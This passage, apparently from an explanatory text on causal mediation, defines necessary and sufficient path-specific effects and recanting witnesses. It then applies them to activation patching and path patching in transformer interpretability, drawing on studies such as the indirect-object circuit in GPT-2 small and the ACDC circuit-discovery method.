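This is the sufficient version, since it measures what the path produces by itself. In the necessary version, the chosen arrows instead carry the baseline values and all other arrows carry the newly computed ones. The effect is Y(x1) minus the result. Steen and Vansteelandt call the two versions "pure" and "total", following the older names for indirect effects.

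We have to choose the arrows more carefully in the necessary version. To sever only X → W → Y, we feed the baseline signal along W → Y and leave X → W alone. If we also fed it along X → W, W would stay at 0. Z copies W, so it would stay at 0 too, and we would also cut the path through Z.

### Three paths and a total of seven

The table gives both versions for each path.

| Path | Output with only this path severed | Effect lost | Output with only this path active | Effect alone |
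|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X → W → Y | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| X → W → Z → Y | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | | 10 | | 4 |

Neither sum equals the total effect of 7, because the term 3ZW contributes its 3 points only if Z and the W that enters the equation for Y have both changed. Severing either path through W removes all 3 points, so the sum of the necessary effects includes them twice. Neither path can produce them alone, so the sum of the sufficient effects excludes them. The other terms contribute 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, so the sufficient effects sum to 4, the total effect is 4 + 3 = 7, and the necessary effects sum to 4 + 3 + 3 = 10.

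Holding W at its baseline value reduces the output to 1, a loss of 6. This is less than the sum of the losses for the two paths through W, which is 9. Changing W alone, with X still at 0, also has an effect of 6. The necessary and sufficient effects of W are therefore equal, so by the measure in the previous section W has no interaction with the direct route. The interaction is between two routes that both start at W, so a study that treats W as a single unit can't detect it.

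We can make the path effects add up by severing the paths one after another and recording the loss at each step. If we begin with X → W → Z → Y, the losses are 5 for that path, 1 for X → W → Y and 1 for X → Y. If we begin with X → W → Y, the losses are 4 for that path, 2 for X → W → Z → Y and 1 for X → Y. Both lists sum to 7, but the loss for the path we sever first includes the whole interaction. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the same pattern for two mediators in a fixed order. One mediator's share includes every interaction that involves it, the other's includes only the remaining ones, and the direct effect includes none.

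Shpitser shows that, for any set of paths, the effect of those paths alone plus the effect lost when all the other paths are cut equals the total effect. Here, the path through Z alone produces an effect of 2, and cutting the other two paths loses 5, which gives the total of 7. The direct and necessary indirect effects add up to the total for the same reason, since the first is a sufficient effect and the second a necessary one.

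### Variables, arrows and whole paths

Researchers describe several different operations as "blocking" a mediator. The table shows what four of them do to the small network when X = 1.

| Operation | Value of W that Z receives | Value of W that Y receives | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix W at 2 in every case | 2 | 2 | 19 |
| Hold W at its baseline value | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sever the arrow X → W | 0 | 0 | 1 |
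| Sever the path X → W → Y | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Fixing W at 2 sets it to a value that neither input produces. That choice accounts for most of the output of 19, which would still be 18 with X = 0. Holding W at baseline sets it to the value it takes in each case under x0, as when the patients keep taking their usual aspirin.

In this network, severing X → W has the same result as holding W at baseline, because X reaches W by only one arrow. If X also affected W through another variable, W would still change through that variable after the arrow was severed. Severing X → W → Y affects only the input Y receives from W, so Z still responds.

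*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) organises these operations into a hierarchy. A node intervention sets a variable to one value for everything downstream. An edge intervention sets it only for one outgoing arrow, so two arrows leaving the same variable can carry different values. A path intervention sets the variable at the start of a path only for that path. Setting a variable is the same as setting all its outgoing arrows to one value, and setting an arrow is the same as setting all the paths that begin with it to one value.

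They advise using edge interventions only where we can at least imagine changing the part of a treatment that acts on one consequence. Their example is nicotine-free cigarettes. If smoking affected heart disease only through nicotine, giving a smoker these cigarettes would have the same effect on heart disease as not smoking, while the smoke would still affect everything else.

Path interventions can do things that edge interventions can't. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a network with two layers, each of which adds its output to a running total:

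A = x + f0(x), Y = A + f1(A)

Suppose we want to know whether the second layer, f1, uses the output of the first, f0. Severing either f0 → A or A → f1 would not isolate the path from x through f0 and then f1. The first cut would also remove f0's direct contribution to Y, and the second would also stop f1 from receiving the original input.

The remedy is to write the network out so that each path has its own copy of the input:

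Y = f1(f0(a) + b) + f0(c) + d

When a, b, c and d all equal x, this is the original network. Setting a to the baseline input and the other three to the new input severs only the path through both layers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the result agrees with Pearl's definition. Path patching applies this idea to transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes its simplest form, which replaces the signal on a single connection with a reference value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat a path-specific effect as the formal target of ordinary activation patching too.

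### Substituting a signal or removing it

Severing a connection here means sending the baseline signal through it instead of the new one. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, explain this with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause complications such as pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. When the arrow from antibiotics to survival is "blocked", it carries only the effect of the antibiotics the patient would have taken without AZT. Patients who would have taken antibiotics anyway still benefit from them, just as patients on Pearl's headache-free drug would keep taking their usual aspirin.

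Deleting a connection is a different intervention. The equation for Y still needs a value for W, so the analyst has to choose one. In a transformer, deleting a head's contribution to the residual stream means setting it to zero, which may be far from any value the head normally produces.

In the small network, severing and zeroing give the same answer because the baseline value of W is zero. If the first equation becomes W = 1 + X, the answers differ. Y now goes from 6 to 19, a total effect of 13. Severing W → Y gives Y the baseline value W = 1, and the output falls from 19 to 12, a loss of 7. Setting the value Y receives from W to zero lowers the output from 19 to 5, a loss of 14. This loss is larger than the total effect because zeroing also removes what W contributed before the input changed.

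Zeroing can still be a reasonable way to measure how much the network depends on a connection overall. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list several sources for the replacement signal, including another input from the data, an altered version of the original input, an average and zero. Each source measures something different, and only a replacement taken from x0 measures the connection's share of the change from x0 to x1.

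### The recanting witness

Severing X → W → Y while leaving X → W → Z → Y intact requires W to have two values in the same case, W(x1) as the input to Z and W(x0) as the input to Y. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a court witness who withdraws one account and gives another. A variable other than the input is a recanting witness if a chosen path runs through it to the outcome and another route from it to the outcome is not chosen.

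In the job-search example, confidence is a recanting witness for the whole effect through re-employment, because it has to take its new level in its effect on finding work but keep its old level in its effects on mental health that lie outside the path of interest.

This causes no difficulty when we know the equations, because we can compute both values of W and send each one where the definition requires, as in the calculations above. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention the logic gates of a digital circuit as units that might make such joint responses available. A deterministic neural network is another example.

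When the equations are unknown, no experiment on the variables alone can recover the effect in general. Avin and colleagues prove this with two models that give the same results in every possible experiment but disagree about the path. The models differ only in how W responds to X in three equally common kinds of case:

| Share of cases | Model A: W(x0), W(x1) | Model B: W(x0), W(x1) |
|---|---|---|
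| One third | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| One third | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| One third | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both models, W equals 1 in two thirds of cases under x0 and in one third under x1. A randomised experiment reveals W under only one of x0 and x1 for each case, so it can't tell the models apart. Setting W or Z directly doesn't help either, because the rest of the system is the same in both models.

Now let W feed the earlier equations, Z = W and Y = X + W + 2Z + 3ZW. With X = 1, the average output is 3 in both models. If we sever W → Y, the output in each case becomes

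1 + W(x0) + 2W(x1) + 3 × W(x0) × W(x1)

The last term depends on how often both values of W are 1 in the same case. This never happens in model A and happens in a third of cases in model B. The average output is therefore 2.33 in model A and 3.33 in model B. The path X → W → Y has a necessary effect of 0.67 in A and −0.33 in B, so even the sign of the effect depends on this frequency, which no experiment can measure.

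The combined effect of the two paths through W is known, because holding W at its baseline value gives an average output of 5 in both models. Only the division of that effect between the paths is uncertain. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) finds the same pattern in a graph with four paths, two of which share an intermediate variable. Under standard assumptions, the data determine the average output before and after those two paths are both switched off, but not the average with only one of them off.

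The uncertainty comes from the product of W(x0) and W(x1). Without that product, the average output after severing would depend only on the average of each value, and ordinary experiments can measure both averages. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are therefore an exception. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) still describes a recanting witness as an obstacle that researchers can generally overcome only with additional restrictions on the model.

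Small details of the graph can determine whether experiments can recover a path-specific effect. In the AZT example, pneumonia affects survival both directly and by leading to antibiotics. If we sever only the arrow from antibiotics to survival, pneumonia becomes a recanting witness, and experiments can't recover the effect. AZT also causes headaches, which lead patients to take painkillers. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so severing the arrow from painkillers to survival is equivalent to severing the arrow from AZT to headaches. Experiments can recover that effect if no hidden cause influences more than one of the variables.

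Avin and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Every path-specific effect that experiments can recover is equivalent to one that severs only arrows leaving the treatment. These arrows may be special because a manufacturer can sometimes separate a treatment into parts that act on different things, as with nicotine-free cigarettes. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that future randomised trials could test, without using nested counterfactuals. It proves that this theory and the nested-counterfactual approach are closely linked except when there is a recanting witness. Splitting AZT into components might give a drug that no longer causes pneumonia, but it would not let a patient have pneumonia for the purposes of survival and not for the purposes of antibiotics.

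## Measuring what one component carries

The simplest measurement in a neural network treats one component, such as an attention head, as the mediator and replaces its whole output, so every later part of the network receives the same substitute. The procedure below extends Heimersheim and Nanda's recipe for activation patching to measure both indirect effects.

1. Choose a behaviour and a number Y that measures it, such as the difference between the logits of two answers.
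2. Choose inputs x0 and x1 that differ in the property of interest and give different values of Y.
3. Choose the component M and the token positions at which to replace its output.
4. Run the model on each input, and record Y and the component's activation.
5. Run the model on x1 with the component's activation from x0, then on x0 with its activation from x1.
6. Subtract to get the effects, repeat for many pairs of inputs, and average.

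Steps 4 and 5 take four forward passes, or runs from input to output:

| Input | Component's activation | Output | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | M(x0) | Y(x0) | Corrupted run |
| x1 | M(x1) | Y(x1) | Clean run |
| x1 | M(x0) | Y(x1, M(x0)) | Noising |
| x0 | M(x1) | Y(x0, M(x1)) | Denoising |

Noising replaces a component's activation in the clean run with its activation from the corrupted run. The necessary indirect effect is how much of the behaviour this removes. Denoising instead puts the clean activation into the corrupted run, and the sufficient indirect effect is how much of the behaviour this restores.

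Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that noising is now the default way to measure a component's importance. It is also the default in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. The library treats the answer people preferred as the clean input and the one they rejected as the corrupted input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends running both tests.

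The average needs a confidence interval. For n pairs, a 95% interval is roughly the mean plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the effect across pairs. The network is deterministic, so the interval reflects differences between prompts. It will be too narrow if many pairs come from a few templates and resemble one another.

In the study of "laughed" and "pushed a rock", Ban and colleagues tested the total effect in this way before looking for mediators. The smallest model had a mean effect of 0.040 and a standard deviation of 1.091. With 164 pairs, that gives an interval from about −0.13 to 0.21, which includes zero. The next model had a mean of 0.314 and an interval from about 0.18 to 0.45. They searched for mediators only in models with a clear total effect, which excluded the smallest. This order is sensible, although direct and indirect effects can also cancel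 and leave a total effect near zero.

### A worked case

Suppose a model gives a logit difference of 3.0 on x1 and −1.0 on x0. With one head's activation from x0, the x1 run gives 2.4. With the head's activation from x1, the x0 run gives 0.5. These numbers are invented. The effects are

TE = 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0

Necessary = 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6

Sufficient = 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5

Interaction = 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9

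The head can produce 1.5 points of the change by itself, but cutting it off from the change reduces the effect by only 0.6 points. The other routes compensate for the remaining 0.9, as in an OR rule.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a more extreme case in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". Over 1,000 prompt pairs, head 9 in layer 9 had a sufficient effect of 2.575 and a necessary effect of only 0.294.

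Rescaling can cause confusion. If 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, the invented head scores 0.85 under noising and 0.375 under denoising. The noising score is the share of the behaviour that survives, so the necessary effect is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. The denoising score is the share that returns, so it is itself the sufficient effect.

Denoising also restores whatever earlier components contributed to the patched activation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron restores it completely, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects both words and the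 head's output. Denoising the head alone has no effect, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". A large sufficient effect for a late component therefore doesn't show that the component did the computation itself.

### Which input is the baseline?

Noising gives the necessary effect only if the clean input is x1, because reversing the change of input swaps the two effects, as in the enzyme example. If we instead take the input that gave 3.0 as the baseline, the run that gave 2.4 measures a sufficient effect, 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6, and the run that gave 0.5 measures a necessary effect, −1.0 − 0.5 = −1.5.

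The term "natural indirect effect" refers to different effects in two studies. Vig and colleagues took "The nurse said that" as the baseline, changed "nurse" to "man", and inserted activations from the changed prompt into the baseline run, which gives the sufficient effect. Ban and colleagues inserted baseline activations into the changed run, which gives the necessary effect, and they pointed out the difference. Someone who treated the nurse prompt as the clean one would also describe Vig and colleagues' experiment as noising. Researchers can avoid ambiguity by stating which input the model ran on and which input supplied the activation.

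### Choosing the pair of inputs

In the sentence about John and Mary, the choice of corrupted prompt affects which components patching finds. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, so patching finds components that track which person receives the milk. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" leaves no repeated name, so patching also finds components that detect the repetition. Replacing all the names but keeping the grammar lets patching find where the model represents the names themselves.

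Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow changes for exploration because these help identify what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed explanation, they advise using a wide range of prompts that varies everything the explanation mentions. The researcher then noises every component outside the explanation and checks that the behaviour persists.

The two inputs should also line up token by token. If one is longer, position 12 may hold a noun in one prompt and a verb in the other, and a patch there changes more than the researcher intended. Answers in reward-model data often differ in length. *reward-lens* copies activations only at the positions both texts have, which makes the patch possible, but the words at those positions may still not correspond.

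### Choosing the mediator

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) survey interpretability research by the kind of mediator each study uses. No mediator is best on all four of their criteria: how little of the network it takes up, how wide a range of data it explains, whether it affects only the behaviour of interest, and how faithfully it reflects the original model.

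| Mediator | Number in GPT-2 small | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 12 | Quick to test them all | Mixes many kinds of information |
| Attention head | 144 | Shows movement between positions | Usually has several roles |
| Neuron in a layer's output | 12 × 768 = 9,216 | Smallest unit native to the model | Often responds to unrelated concepts |
| Direction or subspace | Infinite | Can isolate one concept | Has to be learned, perhaps wrongly |

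A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. To patch one, we change the layer's activation along that direction and leave the rest alone. If h(x0) and h(x1) are the layer's activations and u is a vector of length 1 along the direction, noising replaces h(x1) with

h(x1) + [u · (h(x0) − h(x1))] u

The term in square brackets is the distance between the two activations along u. Patching a single neuron is the special case where u points along one coordinate.

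Researchers find directions in two main ways. Supervised methods need a hypothesis and labelled examples. Distributed alignment search, for instance, starts from a proposed variable, such as the "carry the one" step in addition, and learns a rotation of the layer's coordinates that puts this variable on its own axes. The optimisation in supervised methods can find a concept that the model didn't contain. Sparse autoencoders, which need no hypothesis, learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Training one can take more than a day on a single high-end processor, even for a model with under a billion parameters, and its reconstruction is imperfect.

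Mueller and colleagues suggest learned directions for explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis, supervised subspaces for testing a hypothesis, and whole layers or blocks for deciding where to edit a model. They consider neurons and heads a poor starting point for large models when computing power is plentiful, although much of the evidence about patching comes from experiments on heads.

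*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of using large components as mediators. The researchers patched whole attention blocks and MLPs in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to examine how it weighs sooner rewards against later ones. Across 71 pairs of prompts with explicit time horizons, only the attention block in layer 24 had a noising score for disruption above 0.5. But layers 19 to 31 also held unrelated information, from which a simple classifier could predict with about 95% accuracy how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far. The patching result narrows down where the preference depends on the time horizon, but it doesn't isolate a component that deals only with time.

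The number of runs grows with the number of mediators. Measuring both effects for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 2 recording runs and 288 patched runs per pair of prompts, or 290,000 runs for 1,000 pairs. Testing every possible set of heads would mean testing 2^144 sets. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend starting with large pieces of the network and moving to smaller ones where the effects are large.

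Gradients offer a faster approximation. One forward and one backward pass give the slope of Y with respect to every activation at once, and multiplying a component's slope by the change in its activation estimates its effect:

Effect of M ≈ (slope of Y with respect to M) × (M(x1) − M(x0))

The slope on x1 approximates the necessary effect, and the slope on x0 approximates the sufficient one. Both estimates assume the output changes linearly with the component's value, so they can miss a component that affects the output only when its value changes a lot.

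### Choosing the replacement

Replacing a component's activation measures its part in the change from x0 to x1 only if the new activation comes from the other input, as with a severed connection. Mueller and colleagues describe such replacements as precise but likely to miss components. For example, swapping "The key" for "The keys" finds neurons that respond to grammatical number, but not the other neurons needed to choose between "is" and "are".

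Replacing a neuron's activation with a constant has the opposite weakness, because setting it to zero, or to its average over many texts, removes whatever information it carried. In a sentence about a dog, this could make a neuron that detects the word "dog" look important for grammar. Zero and the average may also be values that no actual input produces. Resampling avoids this second problem by using the activation from a randomly chosen text. Constants are still useful when no suitable second input exists.

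Another method creates the corrupted input by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's words. The researcher then restores clean activations one at a time, which is a form of denoising. This method does not require a second prompt, but the result depends heavily on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding by Zhang and Nanda that, with slightly less noise than the original study used, the model can still give the right answer. When it does, there is little or no total effect to explain.

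### Choosing the outcome

The logit difference is the usual outcome, but it doesn't show which answer's logit changed. If the difference falls from 5 to 1, the right answer's logit may have fallen by 4 or the rival's may have risen by 4. In the first case, the component may only have stopped supporting the right answer, while in the second it promotes the rival. Recording the two logits separately, or the rank of each answer among all possible tokens, distinguishes these cases.

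Some studies use the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, which is the exponential of the logit difference. The choice of measure matters when we add effects. Suppose two components each multiply the ratio by 10, regardless of the other. The proportional increase in the ratio is 9 for each component alone, but 99 for both together. The logit difference increases by 2.3 for each component and 4.6 for both, so there is no interaction on this scale.

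### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues measured bias with this kind of ratio. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The logit difference between "he" and "she" changes by about 4.5.

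The 2,873 prompts combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The intervention changed each profession to "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. The mediators were neurons at the position of the profession. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest version, but only 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the bias came from training. Patching about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them.

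More than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings (the vectors the model starts from) or in the first layer. This is partly expected, because the profession is the only word that differs between the prompts, so replacing its whole embedding is the same as changing the word. A large effect there shows where the information enters the model, but it is little evidence of how later layers use it.

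A second experiment used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Changing "she" to "he" altered which person the pronoun was likely to refer to. The mediators were the attention weights, which determine how much each head draws from each earlier word. Patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching them all, although many of the other heads slightly reduced the effect. In every version except the smallest, more of the total effect passed through the heads than around them.

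Vig and colleagues left out sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. This raised the average total effect in GPT-2 small from 0.115 to 0.249. The filter is reasonable for locating a bias where it occurs, but the larger number doesn't measure the model's average bias.

Vig and colleagues concluded that heads act mostly independently and that neurons reinforce one another. The sum of the heads' separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect, but for neurons in GPT-2 small the sum was 4.0 and the joint effect 112.3. Measuring effects as proportional increases in a ratio may explain much of this contrast. Independent proportional increases multiply, which is nearly the same as adding when they are small, as the heads' were, but not when their joint effect is large. If many neurons each made a small, independent contribution to the logarithm of the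 ratio, a joint effect of 112.3 would correspond to separate effects that sum to only about ln(113.3) = 4.7. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other outcome measures, but the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 is not in itself evidence that neurons interact.

### Subject–verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues used the same design to study grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). They changed a singular subject to a plural one, or the reverse, and measured the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In some structures the verb came directly after its subject, as in "The athlete confuses", while in others adverbs or a phrase with another noun came between them.

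When subject and verb were adjacent, the total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000. These values are large partly because the measure multiplies two preferences. If the model prefers the right verb by a factor of g for singular subjects and k for plural ones, the total effect is gk − 1, so a preference of 32 to 1 in both cases gives about 1,000. Putting adverbs between subject and verb increased the effect, and putting a phrase with another noun there reduced it.

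Finlayson and colleagues then measured the sufficient effect of each neuron and compared layers using the top 5% of neurons in each. When the verb followed its subject directly, the effects grew towards the last layer. When even one adverb separated them, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. A model with random weights showed neither pattern, and attention heads gave no consistent results. The researchers suggested that GPT-2 has separate mechanisms for adjacent and separated verbs.

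The position of the patch may also explain part of this pattern. If the patch is at the subject noun, as it was at the profession in Vig and colleagues' study, then in the adjacent case it is also at the position from which GPT-2 predicts the verb, so even a change in the last layer can affect the prediction. When an adverb comes between the noun and the verb, attention has to carry the information to a later position. A change made at the noun after the last attention block then has no effect on the prediction, even if the model handles both cases in the same way. Patching every position, as Ban and colleagues did, avoids this problem but doesn't show where in the sentence the information is.

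### Finding the missing step

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studies a question similar to the one about Dallas and Austin. Its prompts, such as "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence,", list cities with the capitals of their countries without naming the countries. The model, Gemma-2-27B, could compute the country first or go directly from city to capital.

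The experiment took activations from prompts about a different country and a different fact. One source prompt ended with Oshawa, a Canadian city, and its earlier examples indicated that the answer should be a telephone code. If a head carried the country separately from the requested fact, moving its activation into the Florence prompt should produce "Ottawa", which neither prompt would normally produce. Patching a pair of heads in layer 24, at the last token, had this effect.

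The researchers checked ranks as well as logit differences, because a lower logit difference might only reflect lower confidence in the original answer. One test patched activations from prompts about universities and telephone codes into prompts about cities and capitals. Without the patch, the new country's capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. With it, that capital ranked in the top 10 at least 73% of the time and first more than 40% of the time.

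This is a sufficient effect, since the model ran on the original prompt and only the two heads received new activations. It is strong evidence that the heads can pass on information about the country in a form that later layers use to find a capital. Testing whether the model depends on the heads would require measuring the necessary effect.

The study reports its main effects as a percentage of the original prompt's logit difference. At 100%, the two answers have become equally likely, and a complete reversal would be about 200%. The percentage is not a share of the total effect, because the source prompt asks for a telephone code and the model would not favour "Ottawa" if it read that prompt in full.

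## Measuring what one connection carries

Replacing an attention head's whole output shows how much the head matters, but not which later parts of the network use that output. Two heads may both affect the answer because one feeds the other, or because each writes to the model's output independently. Path patching, which computes a path-specific effect, can tell these cases apart because it changes the signal on one connection and leaves the rest alone.

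### Giving each path its own input

A program normally computes a component's output once and passes the same value to everything downstream. A path-specific effect needs different values on different connections. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by rewriting the network:

1. Draw the network as a graph and find each component whose output goes to more than one place.
2. Give each recipient its own copy of that component and of everything upstream of it. Every path through the network now starts at its own copy of the input.
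3. Feed x0 to the paths to be severed and x1 to all the others, then run the network.
4. Compare the output with Y(x1).

Their two-layer example became Y = f1(f0(a) + b) + f0(c) + d after this rewriting. As an invented example, suppose f0 doubles its input, f1 squares its input, and the input goes from 0 to 1. With all four copies at 1, the output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting only a to 0 removes the effect of the path through both layers, and the output falls by 8 to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Replacing the whole output of f0 sets both a and c to 0, and the output falls by 10. The additional 2 is f0's direct contribution to the output.

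Every severed path receives the same x0, so the software can compute each repeated term once and reuse it instead of building all these copies. Using one x0 also keeps the signals consistent with each other. If three components compute the same function and a later one averages their outputs, giving each of the three a different random input could produce an average that no real input would.

The run computes Pearl's path-specific effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the paths that keep the original input "important" and those whose input changes "unimportant", but the "unimportant" paths are the ones Pearl would select. If x1 is the original input, a single run gives both the necessary effect of the severed paths, which is Y(x1) minus the output, and the sufficient effect of the intact paths, which is the output minus Y(x0). In the example these are 8 and 4, which add up to the total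 effect of 12.

They used the method to test the standard account of how transformers continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In this account, a head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before. A later "induction" head then finds the position that followed the previous "N" and copies the token there. The researchers severed every other path into the induction heads of a small two-layer transformer and measured how much its loss changed on ordinary web text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. A score of 0% means the account does no better than severing all paths through those heads, and 100% means the loss never changes.

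| Paths left intact | Behaviour explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| With routes through first-layer heads that read their own position | 48.6% |
| With matching on up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| With routes that let one head repeat earlier words regardless of context | 73.5% |

The standard mechanism exists in this model, but it accounts for well under half of what the two heads do. The score is limited because it tests only whether the intact paths are enough to produce the behaviour. If a behaviour depended on a majority vote among identical components, any set of paths that included a majority of those components would score 100%.

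### One sender and one receiver

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had introduced path patching in a narrower form, which measures how one attention head (the sender) affects one input of a later component (the receiver). It takes four forward passes:

```
path_patch(x1, x0, sender, receiver):
    Pass A: run on x0; save the sender's output
    Pass B: run on x1; save every head's output, and Y
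    Pass C: run on x1, with
              the sender's output taken from pass A,
              every other head's output taken from pass B,
              and the MLPs recomputed;
            save the input that reaches the receiver
    Pass D: run on x1, with
              the receiver's input taken from pass C,
              and everything after it recomputed;
            save Y
    return Y from pass B minus Y from pass D
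```

Freezing the other heads in pass C stops the sender's change from reaching the receiver through them. The MLPs are not frozen, so the measured connection includes routes through them from sender to receiver. In pass D the change can travel from the receiver to the output by any route. The result is the necessary effect of a set of paths that share one link between heads. Swapping x0 and x1 gives the sufficient effect of the same set, with the sign reversed.

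If the receiver is the final residual stream, pass C already produces the result, so pass D is unnecessary. This version measures a head's direct effect on the output, excluding any effect that passes through later heads.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something. In the earlier sentence about John and Mary, John gives away a bottle of milk, and the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the giver's on 99.3% of 100,000 generated prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A model could solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains.

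For x0 they used the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They then traced the signal backwards from the output. By measuring direct effects, they found three heads that raised the logit difference and two that lowered it. Next they took the inputs of the three helpful heads as the receivers and looked for the senders that mattered, then repeated this step towards the beginning of the network.

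An attention head has three kinds of input: queries, keys and values. It compares the current position's query with each earlier position's key to determine how much to draw from that position, and the values are the content it draws. The three helpful heads copy whichever name they attend to, so the researchers looked for senders that change these heads' queries. They found four, all of which direct attention away from "John". They then looked for senders that change those four heads' values and found the heads that detect the repetition.

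The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, just after the first "John", that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the last word and steer attention away from "John" |
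| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are disabled |

Further experiments examined whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name to avoid ("John"), the position to avoid (where the first "John" stands), or both. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences in which one signal, or both, pointed to the wrong person. Reversing the position signal alone changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, reversing the name signal alone reduced it to 1.77, and reversing both reduced it to −3.16. The position signal therefore matters more. The two effects are also nearly additive, since reversing the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54 when the name signal is right and by 4.93 when it is wrong.

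When Wang and colleagues kept the circuit and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, 87% of the logit difference remained. If the circuit works by avoiding repeated names, repeating the recipient's name should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while with an extra sentence about John the rate was 0.4%. This supports their account of the circuit, though they concede that someone could have found such sentences without it. They also left the MLPs largely unexplained, even though the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled.

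### Searching through every connection

Wang and colleagues chose each receiver by hand. Automating the search means testing a very large number of connections, because the residual stream links every component to every later one.

In GPT-2 small, the components are the embedding, 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the output. With layers numbered from 0, each head in layer l can receive signals from 1 + 13l earlier components. The MLP in that layer can receive signals from the same components and from the layer's 12 heads, and the output can receive them from every earlier component. This gives 11,611 connections, or edges. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately brings the total to 32,491. These two ways of counting explain why *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports around 10,000 edges for this model and other studies report 32,000.

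Exact patching needs a forward pass for each edge, so testing 32,491 edges on 1,000 pairs of prompts takes over 32 million passes. This tests each edge only on its own, but a circuit is a set of edges, and there are 2^32,491 possible sets.

A greedy search avoids testing every set of heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried a simple one on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 30-", which GPT-2 small usually continues with a number larger than 30. They ranked the heads by individual effect and added them in order. Keeping the paths through the top two heads recovered 72.8% of the behaviour, and keeping those through the top eight recovered 98.0%.

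Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied greedy pruning to edges. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a threshold and take the last component that the search hasn't yet visited.
2. For each edge into that component, replace the signal from x1 with the one from x0.
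3. Measure how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. If the increase is below the threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move to the next component back.

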